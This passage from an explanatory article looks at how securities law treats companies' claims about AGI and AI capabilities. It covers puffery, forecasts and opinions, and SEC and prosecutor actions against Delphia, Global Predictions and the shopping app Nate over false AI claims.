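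AGI claims also tend to be vague enthusiasm, forecasts or opinions, and the law is lenient about all three. Courts treat vague enthusiasm as "puffery", on which no sensible investor would rely. The law protects a listed company's forecasts if the company adds proper warnings about what could go wrong, but this protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI was preparing in 2026. An opinion can be unlawful if the speaker doesn't hold it, but that is difficult to prove. Brockman's claim about Astra, for example, was a personal opinion about a term he hadn't defined.

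Regulators have therefore acted on claims they could check against a working product. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them without admitting wrongdoing. According to the SEC, Delphia falsely said its AI used clients' data to choose investments, and Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

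In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought a case against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from investors. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

Investigators can't measure how much of AGI a model has achieved without a fixed definition, whereas they can count the purchases a program completed. If OpenAI falsely told investors that Astra had scored full marks on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, the claim would be about as easy to expose as Nate's. Saying that the "AGI era" has begun carries much less legal risk, but it also gives investors much less information.
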